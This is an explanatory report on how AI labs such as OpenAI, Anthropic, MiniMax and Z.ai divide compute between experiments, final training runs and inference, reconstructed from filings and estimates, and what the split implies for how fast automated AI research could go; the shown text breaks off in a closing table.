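# How AI Labs Divide Compute Between Experiments and Use, and What That Implies for the Speed of Automated AI Research

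## What counts as discovery and what counts as deployment

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, do most of their work on specialised chips in data centres, and people in the field call the computing these chips do "compute". A lab can use compute to find out how to make a better model, or to make that model and run it for customers. Labs rarely disclose the split, so outsiders estimate it from financial accounts, data on released models and research papers. Forecasters use these estimates to work out how much faster AI research would go if AI systems did most of it.

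### How a model comes about

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts in small steps until the model predicts text well. Before training starts, engineers must choose the layout of the network, the mix of data, and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters). Nobody can work out the best choices on paper, so researchers train small models that differ in one choice, keep the changes that help, and test them again at a larger size, because a change that improves a small model can make a large one worse. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), an analysis of logs from the Moshi speech model project, found that architecture design and hyperparameter tuning used 71% of the project's compute, while training the final models used less than 4%.

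The final training run is the run that directly produces the model a lab releases. It begins with pre-training on an enormous collection of text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union, puts the usual length of the largest runs at two to four months. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. The final run also includes post-training, in which the lab trains the model on examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning to reinforce successful attempts at tasks. After release, the lab runs the trained model to produce output, which is called inference, and every reply to a user uses some compute.

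The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that these stages often overlap and repeat in practice. Any line between discovery and deployment is therefore partly a convention. Here, discovery compute is what a lab spends on finding out what works: experiments, tuning runs, failed runs and models it never releases. Deployment compute is what it spends on using what it found: the final training runs of released models and inference for customers.

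This report counts a lab's final training run as deployment, along with serving users. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) describe the more popular division between training and inference, and object that most training spending goes to exploration. Their point about competitors explains why final runs belong with deployment. A lab that learned the recipe from someone else could skip much of the experimenting, but it would still have to pay for its own final run and for every reply to its users. The division is imperfect, since a final run at a new scale also teaches the lab something.

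### Three ratios

"The ratio of research to deployment" can mean any of three things. A hypothetical lab might use 100 units of compute in a year, with 60 going to experiments, 10 to final training runs and 30 to inference for customers.

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments to final training runs | 60 ÷ 10 | 6 |
| R&D compute to inference | (60 + 10) ÷ 30 | 2.3 |
| Experiments to final training plus inference | 60 ÷ (10 + 30) | 1.5 |

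The ratio of experiments to final training runs measures how much searching a lab does per unit of finished training. R&D compute, in the middle row, is an accounting category that combines discovery compute with final training runs. Outsiders often have to use it because they can't separate the two. For example, the research group Epoch AI, which also published Denain and Wu's analysis, merged OpenAI's "training" and "research" expenses into one R&D figure because nobody outside the company knows how it distinguishes them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses the same category when it describes OpenAI's compute in 2025 as roughly evenly divided between R&D and inference. The last row compares discovery with all of deployment, so it is the one to use for estimating how many more chips a lab could move into experiments, which is at most 40 units for the invented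 lab.

How compute is labeled can change a ratio more than any real difference between labs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) relies on a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, a ratio of about 0.3. Denain and Wu put the final runs of released models at roughly a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, which makes the ratio of everything else to final runs about 9. Much of the compute that OpenAI counted as training must have gone to something other than those final runs.

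Forecasters care about the split because AI research depends on experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose AI systems reach expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single leading lab could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, but the lab would have no more chips than before. If progress needs experiments, the automated researchers must wait for chips. If they can learn enough from fewer or smaller experiments, better software alone could speed up AI progress enormously, which forecasters call a software-driven intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Much depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that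 a lab whose research compute equals its training compute can run one experiment at full size or a thousand at a thousandth of the size. The invented lab, at a ratio of 6, could run six or six thousand. A different essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, presents the sceptic's argument that, past a certain point, extra AI systems writing code for experiments add nothing. It doubts this argument because thinking can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than one input replaces another in most industries.

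### Doubtful cases

Some compute is hard to classify as either discovery or deployment. In general, it counts as discovery if the lab gets knowledge from it, and as deployment if the lab gets a released model or an answer for a customer. Four cases need to be decided separately.

Synthetic data generation is the hardest use of compute to classify. Labs use existing models to write training material, then filter it and train on what remains. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a set of projections from 2025, guessed that this took about 20% of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Published rules conflict on how to count it. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, counts the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data towards the total for the model that trains on it, including compute spent on discarded samples. If a lab generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count.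 Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out data that another model could equally well train on, though they concede that the Act's recital explicitly mentions synthetic data generation. Denain and Wu place it outside the final training run.

Synthetic data generation counts as discovery here, mainly for a practical reason. Outsiders usually estimate a final run from the size of the model and the amount of training data, so the compute used to make that data ends up in the remainder, and no account of a lab's spending lists it separately. Discovery figures will therefore be somewhat too high, because producing data in bulk for a released model is closer to applying a known method than to searching for a new one. If 15 of the invented lab's 60 units went on such bulk production, counting those units under final runs would cut the ratio of experiments to final runs from 6 to 1.8 (45 ÷ 25).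 The ratio of R&D compute to inference would stay at 2.3, which is a good reason to trust that ratio more.

The data a model generates in its attempts during its own reinforcement learning does belong to the final run. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* separates inference during training from inference at deployment, and a lab may need a great deal of the former. Erben and colleagues count a computation toward the final run if it updates the final model's parameters or produces inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, and training on that move took about 10¹¹, some 540 times fewer. Both count as training because the system would have had nothing to train on without the generated moves.

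Unreleased models count as discovery, however large they are, because no customer uses them and the lab keeps mostly what it learned from them. The Commission's guidelines exclude from a model's training compute anything that improves it "only through lessons learnt by humans", which is nearly a definition of discovery compute. A model that finishes training in December and reaches customers in February still counts as released, and Denain and Wu allow for this delay by matching a year's spending to the models released one quarter later. Some labs may also keep a large model in-house and use it to train a smaller one that they sell, a technique called distillation. The large model still counts as discovery, and the Commission likewise excludes its training from the smaller model's total. A lab that keeps its strongest model for itself will therefore seem to spend more compute on experiments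 than it does.

A base model that a lab reuses in several releases counts once, as deployment. Each release built on it adds only its own extra training. Denain and Wu follow this rule, and Epoch AI applied it to OpenAI's first reasoning models, assuming that each added between 1% and 30% of its base model's compute. If the invented lab spent 7 of its 10 final-run units on one base model and 1 unit on each of three releases built from it, counting the full base model in every release would give 24 units of final training and lower the ratio of experiments to final runs from 6 to 2.5. The mistake would be easy to catch because the lab's total would come to 114 units instead of 100.

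An AI agent that does research inside the lab, writing code, launching experiments and reading the results, uses inference just as a customer's chatbot does, but it serves no customer. Its compute therefore counts as discovery, on a separate line from the experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar separation. Its list of compute uses puts internal inference, such as coding and research agents, in a different category from external deployment, because a shift towards internal inference could be a sign that AI systems are doing more of the research. Agents need a line separate from experiments because they supply research labour, and a chip that runs an agent can't run an experiment at the same time. Some models of AI progress deal only with the agents. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, "compute" means the inference that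 runs automated researchers, not training. If the invented lab's agents used 10 of the 30 units in its inference budget, the ratio of R&D compute to inference would be 2.3 (70 ÷ 30), but the ratio of discovery to deployment would be 4 (80 ÷ 20). The error from treating the first ratio as the second will grow as labs automate, and few outsiders can correct for it. Even inside a lab, someone has to sort the agents' jobs, since the same agent may test a training idea and then repair the billing page.

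### FLOP, chip-hours and dollars

A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication. Training a standard language model that uses all its parameters to process each token (word fragment) takes about 6 × P × D FLOP, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. In the Commission's example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. This method suits released models, whose size and data are sometimes public, but it is little help with a lab's experiments because nobody outside the lab has a list of them.

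A chip-hour is one chip working, or at least reserved, for one hour. Chips differ in power, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. Turning chip-hours into FLOP takes two more numbers. One is the chip's peak speed, about 989 trillion operations a second for an H100 using 16-bit numbers; with shorter numbers, which some labs now use in training, the peak is higher. The other is utilization, the share of that peak which the work actually achieves. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for training language models. Chips lose the rest because they wait for data to arrive from memory, and because some calculations can't begin until others have finished. The Commission's formula multiplies everything together:

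FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilization

One model in the guidelines took 370,000 H100-hours. At 50% utilization, that is 370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The dollar cost of a run is its chip-hours multiplied by a rental price, which Denain and Wu put at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At $2, the same run costs $740,000. If the chips had reached only 25% utilization, the same number of operations would have taken twice as many chip-hours and cost $1.48 million.

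A ratio in dollars therefore differs from a ratio in FLOP whenever the two sides use their chips unequally well, and they do. Denain and Wu point out that experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, while engineers tune a final run to keep the chips busy. Inference can do worse still; AI 2027 assumed 10%. Here is the invented lab again, with its 100 units read as dollars and with plausible but made-up utilization:

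| Use | Dollars | Utilization | FLOP (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| Final training runs | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Inference | 30 | 10% | 3 |

Measured in FLOP, the ratio of experiment compute to final training compute falls from 6 to 3, while the ratio of R&D compute to inference compute rises from 2.3 to 5.3. These two corrections happen to nearly offset each other, so the ratio of experiment compute to final training and inference compute combined rises only from 1.5 to 1.7.

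Utilization is also a guess in most published estimates. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, and a run at 5% costs four times as much as the same run at 20%. Dollars or chip-hours are better for measuring how a lab divides its chips, since a chip assigned to one job is unavailable for others even while idle, and FLOP are better for estimating how many experiments of a given size the lab can finish. Company accounts are in dollars and model databases are mostly in FLOP, so combining them requires assuming a utilization rate.

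## Reading the split from company accounts

A lab that rents its chips pays cloud companies for them, and the bill covers experiments, final training runs and inference alike. To get the ratio of R&D compute to inference, an outsider needs the size of that bill and some way of dividing it. Ordinary accounts offer a rough division, because most companies separate the cost of revenue (what it cost to deliver the product they sold) from the cost of research and development. The calculation goes like this:

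1. Find what the company spent on compute in the period.
2. If the accounts spread some of that spending over several years, convert it back into what the company spent in this one.
3. Add "training" and "research" together as R&D compute.
4. Take inference from the accounts or, where they don't show it, work it out from revenue and gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue.
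5. Divide the third figure by the fourth.

The method suits OpenAI and Anthropic because they rent nearly all their chips and do little besides AI. It doesn't suit Google DeepMind or Meta's AI lab, whose parent companies use the same kinds of chips for advertising, video feeds and cloud customers. Epoch AI's best guess in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI chips. For Meta, it cites outside estimates of a roughly even split in mid-2025 between frontier AI and the systems that recommend posts and ads. The parent's accounts can't show how a lab divides its compute when even the lab's total is this uncertain.

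### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Reports in The Information and The New York Times gave three compute figures for OpenAI in 2024: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The first two are plain spending, but the third is amortized, meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, under which a $1 billion annual charge represents $2 billion of spending. That puts R&D compute (training plus research) at $5 billion out of a total of $6.8 billion, or about 2.8 times the $1.8 billion spent on inference.

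Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real schedule, and the answer moves with it:

| Assumed schedule | Research compute bought in 2024 | R&D compute | R&D ÷ inference | Inference share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year (no adjustment) | $1bn | $4bn | 2.2 | 31% |
| Two years (Epoch AI) | $2bn | $5bn | 2.8 | 26% |
| Three years | $3bn | $6bn | 3.3 | 23% |

The conversion also assumes that the whole charge came from research compute bought in 2024. If OpenAI had bought $600 million of research compute in 2023 on the same two-year schedule, $300 million of the 2024 charge would belong to that earlier purchase. The remaining $700 million would represent $1.4 billion of new spending, and the ratio would be 2.4. Amortization matters even more when comparing research with training directly. The figure of one research dollar for every three training dollars compares a research cost spread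 over time with a training cost that OpenAI booked at once. On Epoch AI's schedule, the proportion is two research dollars for every three training dollars.

These numbers come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. Epoch AI checked them against revenue. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion that year and lost a great deal of money, which fits a compute bill of roughly $6 billion, and $1.8 billion of inference would leave a believable gross margin of about 50%. A second check uses the 0.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity that OpenAI has disclosed for the end of 2024, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts into the equivalent of 384,000 H100 chips. Starting from the $6.8 billion instead gives 506,000, about a third more, though the error ranges overlap. Both checks mainly test the total. Only the margin is evidence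 about the split, and it is weak evidence, since a margin of 40% or 60% would also have been believable.

For 2025, the same documentation puts OpenAI's cloud bill at $16.3 billion. The compute estimates from spending and electricity agree better that year, at 1.64 million and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reports a roughly even split, which means about $8 billion each for R&D and inference. A 45 to 55 split in either direction would put the ratio of R&D to inference between about 0.8 and 1.2. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute therefore grew by about 60% in a year, while its inference bill more than quadrupled.

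For 2026, only a total for OpenAI's compute spending is available. Greg Brockman, the company's president, testified that it would spend $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Applying the 2025 split to that total would be guesswork.

### Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025

Epoch AI has made the same kind of breakdown for Anthropic and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It inferred Anthropic's breakdown from a few press figures. The Information reported in December 2025 that Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion for the year, so expenses were about $9.7 billion. Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI takes to be R&D compute. The reported gross margin was 40%, so delivering the product cost 60% of revenue, which gives $2.7 billion for inference. The remaining $2.9 billion of expenses covers staff and everything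 else.

MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares to the public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts first, so their figures need much less reconstruction. All amounts here are in millions of dollars:

| Company and period | Revenue | R&D compute | Inference compute | Staff | Other costs | R&D ÷ inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900, including other costs | (with staff) | 1.5 |
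| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 53 | 142 | 38 | 48 | 86 | 3.7 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 27 | 183 | 9 | 72 | 48 | 20 |

The periods differ in length, so only the ratios are comparable across rows. Z.ai's ratio of 20 mostly reflects how little it sold, since a company must pay for experiments before it has customers. Z.ai spent only $9 million on inference, so spending $1 million more or less would have moved the ratio to 18 or 23. MiniMax and Z.ai also publish the weights of many of their models, which lets other companies run them, and the developers' accounts don't include that inference.

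The gross margin is the weakest figure in the Anthropic row. Raising it by ten percentage points lowers the estimate of inference spending by $450 million, so the ratio would be 1.3 at a margin of 30% and 1.8 at 50%. Cost of revenue can also include things other than chips, such as customer support, in which case the $2.7 billion estimate is too high.

The staff column matters later because some estimates of the speedup from automated research start from how labs divide their money between people and compute. MiniMax spent about three dollars on R&D compute for each dollar on staff, and Z.ai about two and a half. For Anthropic, the ratio is 4.1 ÷ 2.9, or 1.4, but this is a floor because the $2.9 billion includes rent, marketing and much else. Anthropic spent $489 million on personnel in the third quarter of 2025 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip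 deal*). Four quarters at that rate would come to just under $2 billion, which would raise the ratio to about 2.1. That total would still include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers.

### Anthropic's IPO filing

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, replaced much of this guesswork about totals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the first-half figures, and Dina reports those for the third quarter from an amended filing:

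| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.163bn | $2.334bn | $2.01 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286bn | $8.945bn | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $0.58 |

The filing makes it possible to test the 2025 reconstruction. Epoch AI's two compute figures for Anthropic add up to $6.8 billion. The investor research site Sacra, on its page *Anthropic*, gives compute expense of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves about $2.4 billion for the last quarter. By subtraction, compute expense was $2.0 billion in the third quarter and about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so $2.4 billion fits well between them. Revenue for the year was $4.6 billion, against the projected $4.5 billion. The December projections were therefore close on both totals, but this doesn't confirm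 that the $6.8 billion was split into $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion.

It is harder to tell whether the filing divides compute between customers and research. The headline expense is a single line for all compute and infrastructure that doesn't separate cost of revenue from research, so Sacra warns that dividing revenue by compute expense doesn't yield a gross margin. However, Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the filing does split the first-half bill, with most of the $8.9 billion going to R&D and less than a third "estimated" to have served Claude customers.

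That gives only limits on the ratio. Inference for customers cost less than a third of $8.945 billion, or $2.98 billion. If everything else was R&D, the ratio of R&D compute to inference was above 2. If some of the rest was neither, "most" means only that R&D took more than half, or $4.47 billion, and the ratio could have been as low as 1.5. An estimated share is also less reliable than the total, because someone had to decide how to allocate chips that do both jobs, or that are kept available for customers and run experiments when demand is low.

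Anthropic's third quarter shows how prices can distort a ratio in dollars. About $5.0 billion of the $9.9 billion went on short-term contracts, which Anthropic says cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term ones. Suppose, for illustration, that short-term chips cost 50% more, that a third of the bill was for serving customers, and that all customer inference ran on short-term chips. The ratio of R&D to inference would then be 2.0 in dollars but 2.7 in chip-hours, because the $3.3 billion spent on inference would have bought only as many chip-hours as $2.2 billion of long-term compute, while most of the R&D would have run on the cheaper long-term chips.

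The filing also updates the staff figures. Dina puts personnel costs at $1.711 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $1.1 billion was stock-based pay. Anthropic spent $5.80 on all compute for each dollar on staff, up from about $4.20 a year earlier. Excluding stock-based pay would raise the 2026 figure to about $16, so anyone who uses this ratio has to decide whether to count stock as a research cost. It probably should count, since researchers would otherwise ask for cash, but its accounting value depends on share prices and on when the awards vest. Staff costs fell slightly from the second quarter to the third only because some option awards had fully vested.

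### Anthropic's compute-allocation metric

Company accounts record spending, but a lab can measure its chip use directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that labs report how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab allocates its compute. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own numbers, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such metrics. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute and AI-driven research and development took about 12%.

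Both figures are shares of R&D compute, so neither measures how much compute went to customers. Adding them would double-count safety research done by AI agents. Anthropic's third-quarter bill was $9.9 billion, or about $750 million a week. If two thirds of that was R&D, a week's R&D compute would be worth $500 million, with $30 million going to safety and $60 million to AI-driven R&D. The shares cover only one week in summer, and Anthropic expects them to shift if AI companies agree to slow down frontier development.

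The 12% figure is mainly useful for judging how much an accounting choice matters, since a company could book its own agents' use of its models as inference or as research. If R&D took two thirds of all compute, AI-driven R&D took 8%. Booking that 8% as research leaves the ratio of R&D compute to inference at 2.0, while booking it as inference lowers the ratio to 1.4 (58.7 ÷ 41.3). Two labs with identical operations could therefore report quite different ratios, though the actual effect may be smaller than this because "AI-driven research and development" could include experiments that agents launch as well as the inference that runs the agents.

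### Whose inference counts

OpenAI and Anthropic have recorded sales differently when customers buy their models through a cloud company, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, that hosts the model. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of the revenue from products that Microsoft hosted, and it didn't pay for the chips. Anthropic records the full amount the customer pays, pays for the chips itself, and gives the cloud company a cut. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic lists this cut under sales and marketing.

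The two companies' inference bills therefore measure different things. In May 2026 Epoch AI guessed that counting Microsoft's inference would add around 25% to OpenAI's compute, and at most 50%; by September it treated 25% as a high estimate. For Anthropic, Epoch AI starts from the $360 million that Anthropic paid its cloud partners in 2025. Anthropic reportedly gives these partners about half of its gross margin on sales made through them, which is 20% to 40% of the revenue if the margin is between 40% and 80%. Epoch AI concludes that these sales came to roughly $1 billion and that the inference behind them used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute.

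Putting the companies on the same footing for 2025 gives these ratios of R&D compute to inference:

| | Partner-hosted inference left out | Partner-hosted inference included |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The published ratios, 1.0 for OpenAI and 1.5 for Anthropic, understate the difference between the two companies. The estimate for Anthropic could be off by a fair amount. At the 40% margin Epoch AI uses in its spending breakdown, a payment of $360 million implies sales of $1.8 billion, nearly twice the documentation's figure. Without those sales, the ratio would be about 2.5.

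The column that excludes partner-hosted inference is better for estimating how many chips a lab could move from customers to experiments, because the lab may not control the chips its partners use. The case for excluding it at OpenAI has become stronger since April 2026, when a new agreement ended OpenAI's share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts. The column that includes partner-hosted inference is better for measuring how much the world uses a lab's discoveries.

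An estimate of inference spending derived from gross margin can also be too high if it includes the partners' cut. If Anthropic's reported 40% margin was calculated after paying the partners, the $2.7 billion includes their $360 million, and inference itself cost $2.34 billion. The ratio would then be 1.75 instead of 1.5.

Free users cause a similar problem. OpenAI serves about a billion people, most of whom pay nothing, and answering them uses chips too. But a company may regard this expense as a way of winning customers and book it as marketing, in which case a gross margin calculated on paying customers omits it. If Anthropic's free users had cost a tenth as much as its paying ones in 2025, and the company had booked that $270 million as marketing, the true ratio would have been 1.4. The error would be larger for OpenAI because it has so many free users. Subtracting R&D from the total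 compute bill gives an inference figure that already includes free users, so that method is safer where the figures allow it.

### Projections, run rates and paper losses

Press reports often give a company's plans alongside its results, and the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's 2024 split is based partly on projections for one quarter. Anthropic's 2025 figures came from projections that The Information called "optimistic", though they turned out well. OpenAI's $50 billion figure for 2026 is a plan, as the year hasn't ended.

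Revenue figures can also mislead. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October 2026, which assumes that the pace of sales at that time continues for a year. The company recorded $33.2 billion in the first nine months. Multiplying the annualized figure by one minus an old gross margin would therefore not give the amount Anthropic has spent on inference. Purchase commitments are even further from current use. Anthropic had agreed to about $895 billion of compute purchases and leases by its November filing, but half of that falls after 2030.

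Losses can mislead too, because the method for Anthropic adds the loss to revenue to get total expenses. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, and adding $16.3 billion of revenue would give expenses of $97 billion. But $72.4 billion of that loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as the company's value rose, which involved no spending on chips or salaries. The operating loss was only $693 million, and adding that to revenue gives expenses of $17.0 billion, 53% of which went to compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI excludes financing costs and such revaluations from its totals for the same reason.

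Leases may make the split harder to read from 2027. Dina describes a $63 billion arrangement in which a new company will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Depending on the terms, accounting rules can divide a lease payment into a charge for using the chips and interest on the money that financed them. An analyst who removes financing costs would then also remove some of the cost of compute.

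### Is the inference share rising?

Meta and Google published their own splits around 2022, before chatbots had a mass audience. Carole-Jean Wu, Ramya Raghavendra, Udit Gupta and colleagues (2022) reported in *Sustainable AI* that Meta divided the power capacity of its AI infrastructure roughly 10:20:70 between experimentation, training and inference. David Patterson, Joseph Gonzalez, Urs Hölzle and colleagues (2022) reported in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that inference used about three fifths of Google's machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021, and training two fifths. If experimentation and training both count as R&D, the ratios of R&D compute to inference would be about 0.4 for Meta and 0.7 for Google. Both companies were then running recommendation, search and translation for billions of people on fairly small models, so these ratios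 are a poor baseline for OpenAI or Anthropic. They are also based on power and energy, not dollars.

The figures for the newer companies are these:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | Inference share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0bn | $1.8bn | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8bn | about $8bn | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over $4.4bn | under $3.0bn | under 33% |

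Inference's share rose at OpenAI, and accounting choices don't explain the increase. Without any adjustment for amortization, inference was still only 31% of the 2024 total. Adding 25% to each year's compute to account for Microsoft's inference raises the shares to 41% and 60%, which is still an increase.

Anthropic seems to have gone the other way, though the evidence is thinner. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the filing that Anthropic's compute spending per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. That fall could suggest a shift from research to serving customers, but it also reflects higher revenue from each chip that served customers. Epoch AI estimates that inference cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate, inference in the first half of 2026 would have cost $9.8 billion, more than Anthropic's whole compute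 bill, so the cost of serving customers must have fallen a lot relative to what they paid.

Whether inference's share of compute fell depends on how much cheaper inference became per dollar of revenue. If inference had kept its 40% share, it would have cost 22 cents per dollar of revenue. Downing's ceiling of a third corresponds to 18 cents. The four-cent difference could come from how Anthropic counts free users, or from costs other than chips in the old gross margin, so the apparent decline may be a change of definition. The increase in Anthropic's R&D spending is more certain, because even the lower limit of $4.4 billion for six months exceeds the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI counted for all of 2025.

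## Separating the final training run from the experiments

R&D compute includes both experiments and the final training runs of released models, and company accounts don't separate the two. MiniMax's prospectus, for instance, has a single line for the cloud costs of training, which covers foundation models, architectural experiments, large evaluations and early prototypes. But the finished models are public, so outsiders can estimate the cost of the experiments by estimating what each model cost to train and subtracting the total from R&D compute spending.

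Epoch AI applied this method to OpenAI's spending in 2024, and Denain and Wu extended it to MiniMax and Z.ai:

1. List the models that the company released in a period starting and ending one quarter later than the spending period.
2. Estimate how many FLOP each final run took.
3. Convert the FLOP into dollars.
4. Add up the costs and divide by R&D compute spending.
5. Repeat the calculation thousands of times, drawing each uncertain input from its plausible range, to see how far off the answer could be.

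The conversion in step 3 turns FLOP into chip-hours and multiplies them by a rental price:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

### Testing the formula on DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published both the size of its model DeepSeek-V3 and the chip-hours used to train it, so the formula can be checked. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, because it sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network. The formula counts only the parameters in use, so pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion would make the result about 18 times as high.

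DeepSeek used H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15% to 35% for pre-training on these chips. The geometric mean of those two figures is 23%. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. With these values, the formula gives 2.63 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, which it priced at $5.328 million.

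The close match is partly luck. A utilization of 15% would have given $8.0 million, and 35% would have given $3.4 million. An analyst who didn't know about the 8-bit numbers and used the 16-bit peak would have estimated $8.1 million.

### GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's other models

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5 or the amount of data behind it, so Epoch AI skipped the FLOP estimate and worked directly from chip-hours. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It estimated that training lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024, and that each chip cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Multiplying the geometric midpoints gives the cost:

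63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The cost is $130 million if all three inputs are at the low end of their ranges and $1.2 billion if all three are at the high end, but either case is unlikely. If the errors are independent and each input is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by that factor, the 10th to 90th percentile range for the cost is about $205 million to $750 million.

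For OpenAI's other models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP and then applied standard assumptions about utilization and price. The table below approximates that calculation using 30% utilization, a price of $2.12, the geometric midpoint of each range, and the assumption that three of the reasoning models were based on GPT-4o and two on GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Epoch AI's range | Midpoint | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
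| GPT-4.5 | (from chip-hours) | | $392m |
| GPT-4o | 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | $44m |
| Sora Turbo, a video model | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ | $20m |
| Five reasoning models (o1, o3 and variants) | 1% to 30% of the base model | 5.5% each | $8m |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | $6m |
| Other models, mainly GPT-4o updates | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o | 10% | $4m |
| Total | | | $474m |

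The final training runs account for 9.5% of OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute, almost the same as Epoch AI's published 9.6%. GPT-4.5 makes up more than four fifths of that total, so the company-wide share depends largely on how many chips in one building trained that model, and for how long. If GPT-4.5 cost $205 million, the share would be 6%, and if it cost $750 million, the share would be 17%. Sora Turbo's cost has the widest range, but even its upper end would raise the share only to 13%.

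The one-quarter shift matters even more here. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so a list of models released in calendar 2024 would have left it out and put the share below 2%. A shift of one quarter was only just long enough to include it, because training had probably ended about five months before the release. If a lab held a large model back for longer, the estimate could be too high or too low, depending on which year's list the model fell into.

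Denain and Wu estimated the uncertainty in the total with a simulation of 50,000 draws. In each draw, they sampled one utilization for each kind of training and one price, applied them to every model, and recalculated the total. They used common values because utilization and price depend mostly on the technology and the market at the time. This choice widens the error bars, because an error in a common price doesn't cancel across models. If a company had released ten models of equal cost with independent pricing errors, the errors would partly cancel, and the total would have about a third of the relative error of a single model.

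### Final runs at three companies

In all three companies, final runs took a minority of R&D compute spending:

| Company | Final runs as a share of R&D compute | Experiments ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 9.4 |
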